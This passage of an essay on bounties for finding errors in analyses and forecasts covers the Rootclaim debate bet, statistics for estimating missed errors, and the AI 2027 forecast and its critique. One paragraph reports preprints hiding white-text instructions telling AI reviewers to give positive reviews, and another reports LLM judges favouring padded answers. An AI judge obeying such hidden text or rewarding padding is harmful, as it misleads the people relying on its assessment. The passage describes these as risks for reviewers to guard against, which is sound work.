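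Both sides agreed on two judges, the microbiologist Will Van Treuren and the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer. They followed about 15 hours of recorded debate over three sessions and also considered written evidence. In February 2024 both decided that the virus had more likely spread to people from animals. They published their reasons, and Miller won the money.

The arrangement kept the author from being the judge of its own analysis. Rootclaim had published the analysis and put up the stake, yet it lost the bet without agreeing that it was wrong. It objected afterwards that a live debate favours whoever can recall the most details on the spot, and that the judges had reasoned badly about probabilities.

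The first objection is partly fair. Miller was extremely well prepared, and a weaker opponent with the same evidence might have lost. The judges' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because both judges watched the same debate. Scott Alexander, who had run the adversarial collaboration contests, compared the probabilities that several people, including the judges, had calculated after the debate, and found that they differed by many orders of magnitude. The verdict did not settle the wider dispute either. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

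A sponsor who copies this format gets a fair decision about who gets paid, but not necessarily the truth. The sponsor should ask for written arguments, so that memory matters less, and pay the judges the same whatever they decide. It should also drop the matching stake, because the risk of losing $100,000 would discourage not only junk but also nearly every researcher who might have a good objection.

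### AI systems as triagers and judges

AI systems are much better at noticing that something is wrong than at judging how much it matters. Of the 45 findings that Anthropic's system called security flaws, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only five were security flaws. In May a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" flaws in curl, and the curl team accepted one. According to Stenberg's newsletter, a security engineer working with OpenAI produced 22 issues in June, and the team again accepted one. Stenberg says human reporters are also bad at rating severity. GPT-5 and human reviewers often disagreed about which mistakes in AI papers were substantive. A sponsor can use AI systems to group duplicates, rerun calculations and check quotations, but a person should decide whether an error is serious.

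AI judges can also be swayed by how a text is written. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on answers padded by repeating a list in different words. Two of the models preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The models also tended to favour whichever answer came first. All three are now very old, and GPT-4's lower rate suggests that better models resist crude padding. Subtler persuasion is harder to rule out, and entrants can now ask an AI system to make a weak criticism as convincing as possible.

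Some authors have tried to manipulate AI judges. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research preprints containing instructions that told AI reviewers to give a positive review, hidden by methods such as white text on a white background. A sponsor should convert every entry to plain text and look for such instructions before an AI system reads it.

Judges seem to be more accurate when an opponent can reply. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after two stronger models had argued for opposite answers and quoted from the story. Human judges went from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, probably because a true answer is easier to defend when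 an opponent can attack a false one. Unlike those questions, most disputes about AI forecasts don't have a known answer in a text that both sides can quote. Still, a sponsor can easily ask whoever wrote the analysis, or an AI system, to answer each criticism before anyone judges it.

The sponsor could also test an AI judge on ten submitted criticisms that people have already judged. The sponsor would have an AI system rewrite each one in a plainer and a more polished style, then compare the judge's scores for the two versions. If the polished versions score higher, the AI judge should not decide who gets paid.

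## Estimating how many errors remain

A sponsor who has paid for every valid report still has to decide how far to trust the corrected analysis. If nobody claims the bounty for a fatal flaw, meaning one that would reverse the decision, the analysis may be sound, or the people who could have found one may never have looked.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Bayes' rule says how much the silence should change the sponsor's mind. If p is the probability of a fatal flaw before the search, and d is the detection rate, meaning the chance that the programme would have found an existing flaw, the probability after an unclaimed bounty is

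p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose 50 of 100 reports have a fatal flaw. If checkers expose 60% of the flawed reports, 70 bounties go unclaimed, 20 of them on flawed reports. The probability that a report with an unclaimed bounty is flawed is then about 29%, down from 50%. If checkers expose only 10%, 95 bounties go unclaimed, 45 of them on flawed reports. The probability is still about 47%, so the sponsor learns almost nothing from an unclaimed bounty.

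| Detection rate | Probability of a flaw, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 30% | 41% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

The detection rate is easy to overestimate because several things have to go right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a competent person looks, a 60% chance that they find the flaw, a 90% chance that they report it and an 80% chance that the judge accepts the report. The detection rate is then about 35%, and if no one reports a flaw, the probability that one exists falls only from 50% to about 40%. If the prize is too small to attract anyone, as the $3,000 prize was in the contest example, the detection rate is zero.

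The sponsor can also use the probability that a flaw remains to decide whether to keep searching. In the invented forecast, the chance of a decisive flaw was initially 10%, which made a search worth at most $150,000. After a search with a 60% detection rate finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.3%, and the next search is worth at most about $64,000.

All of this depends on d, which the sponsor has to estimate somehow.

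### What reviewers missed when editors planted errors

Medical editors have measured detection rates by planting errors in manuscripts. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. *Peer review: reform or revolution?* (1997), by the journal's editor, Richard Smith, reports that nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number found.

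The *BMJ* then tested whether training would help. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial with 609 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors that the team had inserted. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package and a control group got neither.

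| Paper | When | Major errors found, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| First | Before training | 2.58 on average, similar in all groups |
| Second | Two to three months after training | Control 2.13, workshop 2.96, self-taught 3.14 |
| Third | About six months later | Control 2.71, workshop 3.18, self-taught 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more of the nine errors in the second paper. On the third, the differences were no longer significant after the team adjusted for reviewers' starting scores. Four in five workshop participants had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten such studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors.

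Reviewers found some errors much more often than others. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which over 60% of those who rejected the papers noticed. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. In an earlier experiment with a fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. An invalid inference of that kind could easily be a serious error in a strategy report.

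Real errors can be even harder to find. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers to check the tables and figures of one published heart trial for pairs of statements that could not both be true. The paper contained 39. Readers missed 95.3% of them on average, 62% found none, and 82% missed even the easiest one. Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent about 20 minutes, but published researchers who spent at least that long found only 11.5%. The readers also found two discrepancies that Cole's team had missed before the study.

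These figures are probably too low for a paid check of a strategy report. Schroter's reviewers worked unpaid, and some may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. A specialist with a week and a fee should do better, but how much better is unknown. A sponsor would have to test its own checkers to find out.

### Measuring a checker with planted errors

Suppose the sponsor plants ten errors in a review copy and the checker finds six, for an estimated detection rate of 60%. If a reward for finding a fatal flaw then goes unclaimed, the probability of such a flaw would fall from 50% to 29%, as before. But with only ten planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the probability of a fatal flaw could be anywhere from 43% to 11%.

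The same test gives a rough count of real errors. If the checker also finds nine errors that nobody planted, and finds real errors as easily as planted ones, there are about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, and about six of them are still hidden.

Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, as Litvak's may have been, so the detection rate looks too high. One remedy is to put back real errors. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) recount in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* that software researchers did this in the 1990s to test methods of counting defects. The researchers restored to each document 15 to 29 defects that its authors had made while writing it or that had come to light later in development. A sponsor of strategy analysis could reuse mistakes that reviewers found in its earlier reports, including wrong numbers, a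 few weak modelling choices and a deleted caveat.

The sponsor should score a person only on the planted errors that its AI systems miss, as with real errors. It also has to repeat the test when it changes models, because detection rates can change quickly. Aggarwal and Singh report in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that the best AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 37% of planted software flaws in 2024 and 86% a year later.

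### Planting an error to attract checkers

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) extends the contest model described earlier and proposes planting errors for a different purpose. If the company plants a flaw and announces that it has done so, searchers know that at least one prize is available.

In the earlier example, where a search costs $500, nobody enters for a $3,000 prize. If the sponsor instead offers $1,500 for the real error and $1,500 for a planted one that every searcher would find, the model predicts about four searchers. If there is a real error, they would have a 70% chance of finding it between them. The expected payout is about $2,000, which equals the total cost of their searches.

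In the model, the sponsor needs only one planted error. Planted errors help the sponsor only by making the search worthwhile, and a dollar offered for an easy error raises a searcher's expected winnings more than a dollar offered for a hard one. The sponsor should therefore put all the money for planted errors on the easiest one.

A planted error helps most when the sponsor would gain a lot from finding a real flaw, when such a flaw probably exists, or when the budget is small. In one example from Gersbach and colleagues, a company has two possible searchers and a budget equal to a quarter of what the real flaw is worth to it. Planting a flaw raises the chance of finding the real one, if it exists, from 12% to 21%. If the budget were more than about 47% of the real flaw's value, the company could attract as many searchers as it wanted without planting anything.

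The weak point is the assumption that a person who searches once has a chance of finding every flaw. In a long forecast, a checker might find the planted arithmetic mistake in an hour, collect $1,500 and never open the chapter on computing power. The sponsor could reduce this risk by planting the error inside the premise it most wants people to examine. But an error that everyone finds can't show how well people search, so a sponsor who wants to measure that as well as get the premise examined has to plant a set of realistic errors alongside the easy one.

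An easy planted error shows whether anyone is reading. If nobody reports it, the lack of reports about real flaws is little evidence that there are none. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that companies first read the reports of people who found the planted flaw, since fewer than a quarter of submissions on the major bounty platforms were valid in a 2017 study. This would work less well now, because someone who pastes the whole document into a chatbot would probably find an easy error too.

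### How to plant errors honestly

A sponsor should never plant errors in a published report, because somebody may quote a false number before the sponsor corrects it, as politicians quoted Reinhart and Rogoff's average. Planted errors belong only in numbered review copies that go to named checkers before publication, with a notice on every page that the copy contains deliberate errors. A sponsor therefore can't use them in an open bounty on a report that is already public. Checkers could also find the planted errors by comparing the altered copy with the public one. Some of Schroter's reviewers found the original papers through literature searches, and a few then looked harder because they realised that someone had tampered with the text.

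Telling checkers that some errors are planted probably won't spoil the measurement. One of the five groups in Godlee's experiment did not know it was in a study, and the number of weaknesses found did not differ significantly between groups. The sponsor can say that errors were planted without saying how many.

The report's author also has to agree to having errors inserted. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a good precedent, in which the organisers got permission from the original authors, inserted ten errors into each of five published papers and made the full list of errors available afterwards.

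Checkers also need protection from the sponsor, who could dismiss an embarrassing error by claiming to have planted it. The simplest safeguard, which Gersbach and colleagues mention, is to have a notary certify the planted error before the search starts. The sponsor could instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the list of planted errors. Nobody can work out the list from the code, but once the sponsor releases the list, anyone can check that it matches. The sponsor should pay for planted errors as well as real ones, because a checker does the same work to find either.

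When the check ends, the sponsor sends every checker the list of planted errors, publishes it with the detection rate, and compares the final report with a clean master copy to make sure no planted error remains.

### Comparing two checkers' lists

Capture-recapture estimates the number of hidden errors without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. If they mark 41 frogs in a pond, and six of the 62 frogs they catch a week later have marks, they estimate that the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs.

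For a report, two checkers work separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six errors are on both lists. The second checker found six of the first one's 12, so that person seems to find about half of the errors. If the ten they found are half of the total, there are about 20 errors. In general,

total = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of errors on both. The checkers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four are still hidden.

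With numbers this small, a single decision about whether two criticisms match can noticeably change the estimate. If the judge decides that one matched pair is really two different criticisms, m falls to five, the estimated total rises to 24, and the number still hidden rises from four to seven. The statistician Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples and still works when the lists have nothing in common, gives an estimated total of 19 for the original example, with a rough 95% interval that reaches 25.

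The formula relies on four assumptions.

- The checkers work independently and don't see each other's lists.
- Every error is equally easy to find, although one checker may be better than the other.
- Every reported error is real, and the judge can tell when two reports describe the same one.
- Nobody corrects the report between the two checks.

The second assumption almost never holds, and this usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose a report has ten easy errors, which each checker finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average each checker finds 11 errors, nine easy and two hard, and about 8.3 are on both lists. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 15 errors. The checkers have found about 14 of them, so the sponsor would think one was left when there were about 16. The estimate is too low because the errors on both lists are almost entirely easy ones.

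False reports push the estimate up, because a nonexistent error will rarely appear on both lists. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where they could count exactly how often each file uses results from other files. They compared the complete list with the results of a simple text search, of which 18% were wrong, and the formula gave 1.22 times the true number. The estimate is also too high when checkers specialise. An economist and a hardware engineer may share no findings on a forecast because they read different chapters.

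### What happened in software inspection

Researchers at Bell Labs began using capture-recapture in software inspections in the early 1990s. In an inspection, several engineers read a design or a piece of code and list its defects. Inspections find only 57% of defects on average, according to a literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999). A company could use a capture-recapture estimate of the missed defects to decide whether to inspect a document again. Few companies did second inspections, and over half of the people surveyed at Hewlett-Packard had never reinspected anything.

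Tests of capture-recapture in software inspections gave mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method's assumptions don't fully hold in practice, so it underestimates the defects that remain. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) concludes that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), who used inspections of NASA requirements documents in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, warned that even the best version occasionally gives a wildly wrong estimate, and that a manager can't tell which estimates to trust.

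El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about small teams. They simulated inspections by two people and measured how close the estimates were to the true number of defects and how often they led to the right decision about reinspecting. Chapman's formula did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. That is a low bar, but it is relevant to sponsors of strategy analysis, since most would otherwise stop after one check. A sponsor with two lists should treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate of remaining errors is a good reason to pay for another check, but an estimate near zero is not a good reason to stop.

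Sponsors can get better estimates from four or more checkers, because they can then allow for some errors being harder to find than others. The simplest form of one such method, the jackknife, multiplies the number of errors that only one checker found by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of checkers, and adds the result to the number of different errors found. If four checkers find 16 different errors and eight of those appear on only one list, the estimate is 16 + 0.75 × 8 = 22.

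Even so, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the research evaluated the method and that experience of applying it was still needed.

Software testers have since tried the method on open crowds. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) treats each batch of crowd reports as a new capture. In its worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, and the estimated total is 24. A strategy bounty could do the same, but only if it records duplicates. If a sponsor pays only the first finder and publishes each error as soon as someone reports it, later checkers have no reason to report it again, and the formula fails without that overlap.

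A sponsor who corrects errors between checks can use a different formula, which Aggarwal and Singh take from the security researcher Dan Geer. Two teams search one after the other with equal effort, and the sponsor removes what the first team finds before the second starts. If the first team finds n₁ errors and the second finds n₂, the estimated original total is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). For example, if the first team finds 12 errors and the second finds six more, there were originally about 144 / 6 = 24, and about six remain. This estimate also tends to be too low, because the first team will have found most of the easy errors.

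### Errors that none of the checkers can see

Neither the overlap between lists nor the decline in new finds can reveal an error that no checker has any chance of noticing. Planted errors don't help either, because the sponsor can plant only the kinds of error it can think of. Suppose two forecasters who learned the subject from the same reports check the invented forecast and find the same ten errors. The formula then gives a total of ten, which implies that none remain. But both forecasters may have failed to question whether the date is what the funder needs to know.

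A new kind of checker can find errors that earlier ones missed. Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, had been through decades of security review and had a mature bounty programme. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 of its files in two weeks, and Mozilla confirmed 22 security flaws, 14 of them of high severity. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for HackerOne and so have a commercial interest, conclude that earlier methods had found only a small share of the flaws, which is plausible for Firefox. An estimate based on the overlap between earlier hunters' reports would have counted only the kinds of flaw those hunters could find.

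The sponsor can at least include such errors in the calculation. In the example of 100 reports, 50 of which have a fatal flaw, suppose ten of the flaws are of a kind that none of the checkers would recognise. Even if the checkers expose the other 40, 60 bounties go unclaimed, and ten of those are on flawed reports. The probability that a report with an unclaimed bounty has a fatal flaw therefore can't fall below about 17%, however many similar people the sponsor pays to look. The figure of ten is a guess, and nobody can measure it by repeating the same search.

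To lower it, the sponsor has to bring in people who disagree about what matters, such as a civil servant who would have to carry out the plan or a researcher who rejects forecasts of this kind. Their lists will overlap very little with the forecasters', so the formula will give a high and unreliable total. The sponsor should leave their objections out of the count and read them one by one.

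## Testing AI forecasts

The best-documented bounty on a strategic forecast is the one on AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group offered to pay people who found errors, and a critic found several in the part that predicts dates. The group has since explained in detail how and why its predictions changed.

### What AI 2027 claimed

In the story, AI systems at a leading American company come close to automating programming in early 2027. China steals the company's AI, and within about a year self-improving AI becomes far better than any human at every kind of mental work. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI. In the other, the race continues and AI with its own goals kills almost everyone in 2030. Nearly a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

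*AI 2027* used that year because its authors thought it was one of the most likely single years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but their medians (the dates by which they saw a 50% chance) were later. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

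A supplement, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. It used two methods. One extended METR's trend in time horizons until AI could do long enough tasks. Lifland thought these would be tasks that take a person ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The other method estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for the skills it doesn't test. A version of the supplement on the Alignment Forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, reported that every forecast gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder in 2027.

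Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, though some saw only parts of it. The AI Futures Project also invited criticism from anyone, on terms set out on its *About Us* page.

| What a reader provides | What the authors offer |
|---|---|
| An error in the work | $100 |
| An argument that changes their minds on an important forecast, so that they would have written a substantially different scenario | At least $250 |
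| A high-quality alternative scenario | $2,500 |
| A disagreement about a forecast | A bet, if they can agree on one |

### A curve that hardly depends on its starting point

Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit and LessWrong, found the most important problem within weeks. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal expanded on it in a critique almost as long as the supplement.

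The time-horizon method gave roughly 40% of its probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 months, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon within 45 months of April 2025, or by about January 2029, whatever the time horizon was at the start. The supplement started from 15 minutes, and Johnson tried 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. If AI needs a time horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, the curve reaches it before then from either starting point.

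| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Time on the superexponential curve | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

On the superexponential curve, a starting point 60 billion times lower delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. With ordinary doublings, the delay would be more than 13 years. Johnson ran the full simulation, which also gave weight to slower curves, from a starting point of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved out to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

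The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. With a 5% reduction, the progression from 15 minutes would take 51 months, and with a 15% reduction, 28 months. The forecasters had used exactly 10% in every run of the simulation and had barely explained why, which on the severity scale counts as a key premise lacking support.

The forecasters admitted to Johnson that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way. But the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* argues that nobody should apply it to what Johnson had called "a sloth with an abacus", because the reasons for expecting faster doublings hold only for AI that already has some general skills. That is a fair defence of a formula meant for a limited range, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10%.

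Lifland favours a superexponential curve mainly because he expects AI to eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so he argues that the curve must bend upwards at some point. He also thinks that moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how soon the curve will bend. titotal fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well. The time horizon became infinite by 2030 on one curve but was only a few months by then on the other.

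### The graph, the benchmark and the release dates

Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario in a livelier style, and Kokotajlo also shared a published graph of the superexponential curve as new AI models came out. titotal discovered that the forecasting model had not produced this curve. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. The graph left out METR's two earliest data points, which fitted the curve badly, and the version on the website showed one AI model's time horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15. People who compared new AI models with this graph were therefore not testing the forecasting model's curve.

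The RE-Bench method's code also differed from its description. The supplement fitted a curve to past scores, which implied that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead used the forecasters' own guesses, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the guesses in a table in the supplement. The dates were also inconsistent with the time-horizon trend. In one version of the model, AI progress in effect stopped for almost two years and then continued as before.

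One of the arguments for faster doublings actually supported slower ones. The argument was that the trend should be steeper because AI companies now release models sooner after training them. Suppose a company finishes one model in January 2023 and releases it seven months later, then finishes another in January 2025 and releases it after one month. The releases are 18 months apart, but the models were finished 24 months apart. Release dates therefore make progress look faster than it was, and correcting for the delay makes the trend flatter.

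titotal also ran the model backwards. It assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, and by titotal's calculation this implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

### The $500 reply

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal posted it, and he and Kokotajlo replied at length. They awarded titotal $500 and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative. They dropped the argument about release dates and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They said they had not had time to look closely at the point about research speed-ups, but that the size of the effect seemed reasonable.

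They did not accept titotal's main conclusion. They still thought that the superexponential curve was plausible, that forecasters have to include important factors even without data on them, and that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. The probability of that was still about 25% to 40% in an updated version of the model, which they had quietly put online before the critique appeared.

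Their reply originally said the critique was not strong enough to move their median significantly, but Lifland later edited it to say that the resulting changes plausibly would. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. He has not said how much each contributed.

### Separating criticism from new evidence

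| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and downlift |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress than expected |

The rebuilt model came out in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares it with the time-horizon method, using Lifland's median settings and the superexponential curve in both. The forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

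| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years later |
| New settings, mostly for how time horizons grow | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new data, which showed that time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old settings predicted. The rest came from rethinking the model, as the authors acknowledge.

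The largest change was to the research speed-up, the part of the critique that the authors had not examined closely in June. They had overlooked that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the effect of AI systems that were not yet superhuman. titotal had not identified either cause, and the authors might have found both anyway when they rebuilt the model, but running the model backwards had pointed to a problem with the speed-up six months earlier.

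Another critic, Steve Newman, had argued in spring 2025 that a single bottleneck would prevent AI research from speeding up as much as the scenario needed. The authors endorsed a reply that Newman should have addressed limits on computing power directly. Those limits later accounted for a year of the December change.

In 2026 the evidence pointed to earlier dates instead. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. METR had revised its tests and measured new models, and both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling faster. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier again.

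The model was badly flawed, but the date in the title now looks less far-fetched than it did in January 2026. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that time horizons doubled every 4.5 months, and titotal objected that they should have used the slower long-run trend. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months and Lifland estimated 4.5. A judge who paid titotal for that objection in June 2025 would have paid for one that turned out to be wrong, but the objection to the unexplained 10% would still have deserved a prize.

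### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Lifland and Kokotajlo called their model of AI timelines the "least bad" one. They argued that an explicit model shows readers where an estimate comes from and lets critics attack it, and they challenged anyone who disliked theirs to build a better one. One commenter defended the model by asking which less shoddy one people should base their decisions on.

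titotal's answer was that people should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and should not trust a model just because nobody has a better one. Other commenters gave examples of models that had been worse than nothing, such as the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and Reinhart and Rogoff's work on debt. A defender of the scenario replied that a plan good for every timeline may not exist. Someone who expects AGI in three years might take a job in government now, while someone who expects it in 30 might spend a decade becoming an expert first.

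The forecasters are right that publishing their model improved it. Johnson could try 15 nanoseconds only because the code was public, and nobody can test an intuition by running it from 2022. But the public also saw a gripping story backed by several research supplements, and many readers must have assumed that the dates came from data when they depended heavily on the forecasters' judgement. Lifland conceded that readers could get the wrong impression, but he hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared that people outside his community would then dismiss the forecast entirely.

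That was a poor reason to leave it out. The post on the December model says near the top that only some of the settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. With that warning, an explicit model is better than none. Readers should still give such a model less weight than its precision suggests, as Lifland does. In April 2025, the model's output at the time for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes he hadn't found.

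### What $500 paid for

titotal wrote the critique in spare time, read through the code, drew about a dozen new graphs and corresponded with the authors for weeks. If that took 40 hours, which is probably too low, $500 comes to $12.50 an hour. By the break-even formula for bounties, a checker who can earn $100 an hour would want $4,000 for the same work, even if certain of being paid.

The payment was also small compared with what the corrections could be worth to a funder. Few readers of AI 2027 had much money depending on the exact date, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, earns nothing from a correction. But a funder planning grants around a superhuman coder arriving in 2027 could sensibly have paid $5,000 to $10,000 for this critique.

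The $500 was more than the published rate, which would have paid $300 for the three mistakes the authors listed. The rate was the bigger problem, because at $100 per error, a wrong label on a graph earns as much as an unsupported curve that drives the forecast. The $250 for changing the authors' minds is better, but the authors decide whether they have changed their minds, and here they changed their answer after replying. A sponsor could pay part of the prize when the critique arrives and the rest six months later, when the effect on the forecast is clearer.

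The case is weak evidence that bounties attract critics. titotal wrote the critique because the scenario kept spreading and people were basing life decisions on it, and would probably have written it without payment. Johnson had already raised the central problem, though not in a long post, so under a rule that pays only the first finder, titotal would have earned nothing for explaining it properly. titotal checked only one of the scenario's supplements, so readers can learn little from the critique about errors in the others.

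### Preparing a forecast for checkers

The case suggests several things a forecaster should do before offering a bounty.

Forecasters should publish their code, settings and equations. The AI 2027 code was public and only about 300 lines long, but the supplement described the superexponential curve in words, so titotal had to work out the formula. Forecasters should also use the published code to draw every graph they share.

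A forecast should state exactly what it predicts and under what conditions, because a checker can't otherwise show that it is wrong. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year in AI 2027 with a new median and reported that the forecasters had delayed their prediction. The forecasters complained, but admitted that they had not displayed both figures prominently. They also didn't make clear until August 2026 whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed the opposite of what others had.

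Forecasters should show which inputs drive their results. The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues includes a model simple enough to check by hand. It extrapolates "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers work. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and thought that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. He expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so he would expect an automated coder around May 2028.

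| Input changed | New date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest figure consistent with a METR study. A critic can see from the table that the present uplift is worth investigating. In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he wished more people would pick the setting they thought was most wrong and write up why.

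Adding questions that events will soon answer helps test a forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting website, did this for AI 2027 with the authors' help, turning the scenario's milestones in AI ability, international rivalry and government oversight into questions open to anyone. The authors also grade the scenario. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of its pace. They had expected China to bring its AI projects together by mid-2026, which had not happened, and their least accurate prediction was how prominent AI would be in an opinion poll. Such grades are useful for adjusting a forecast, but they are weaker evidence about its later stages. In the Persuasion Tournament, good short-term forecasters did not hold distinctive long-term views.

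Forecasters can invite rival models, preferably before publication. AI 2027 printed its own forecast of superhuman coders beside a slower one from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Its prize for alternative scenarios has done less well, and Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped. Several people had worked on AI 2027 for more than a year, so $2,500 probably could not buy a rival of similar quality. A METR researcher separately published a smaller rival, a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Simplifying someone else's public model takes far less work than writing a scenario, and a sponsor could commission it for a few thousand dollars.

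### Paying when the answer is years away

Many disputes about forecasts can't be settled yet. A sponsor can still pay people for good judgement, either by waiting for the outcome or by using other people's opinions as a proxy for it.

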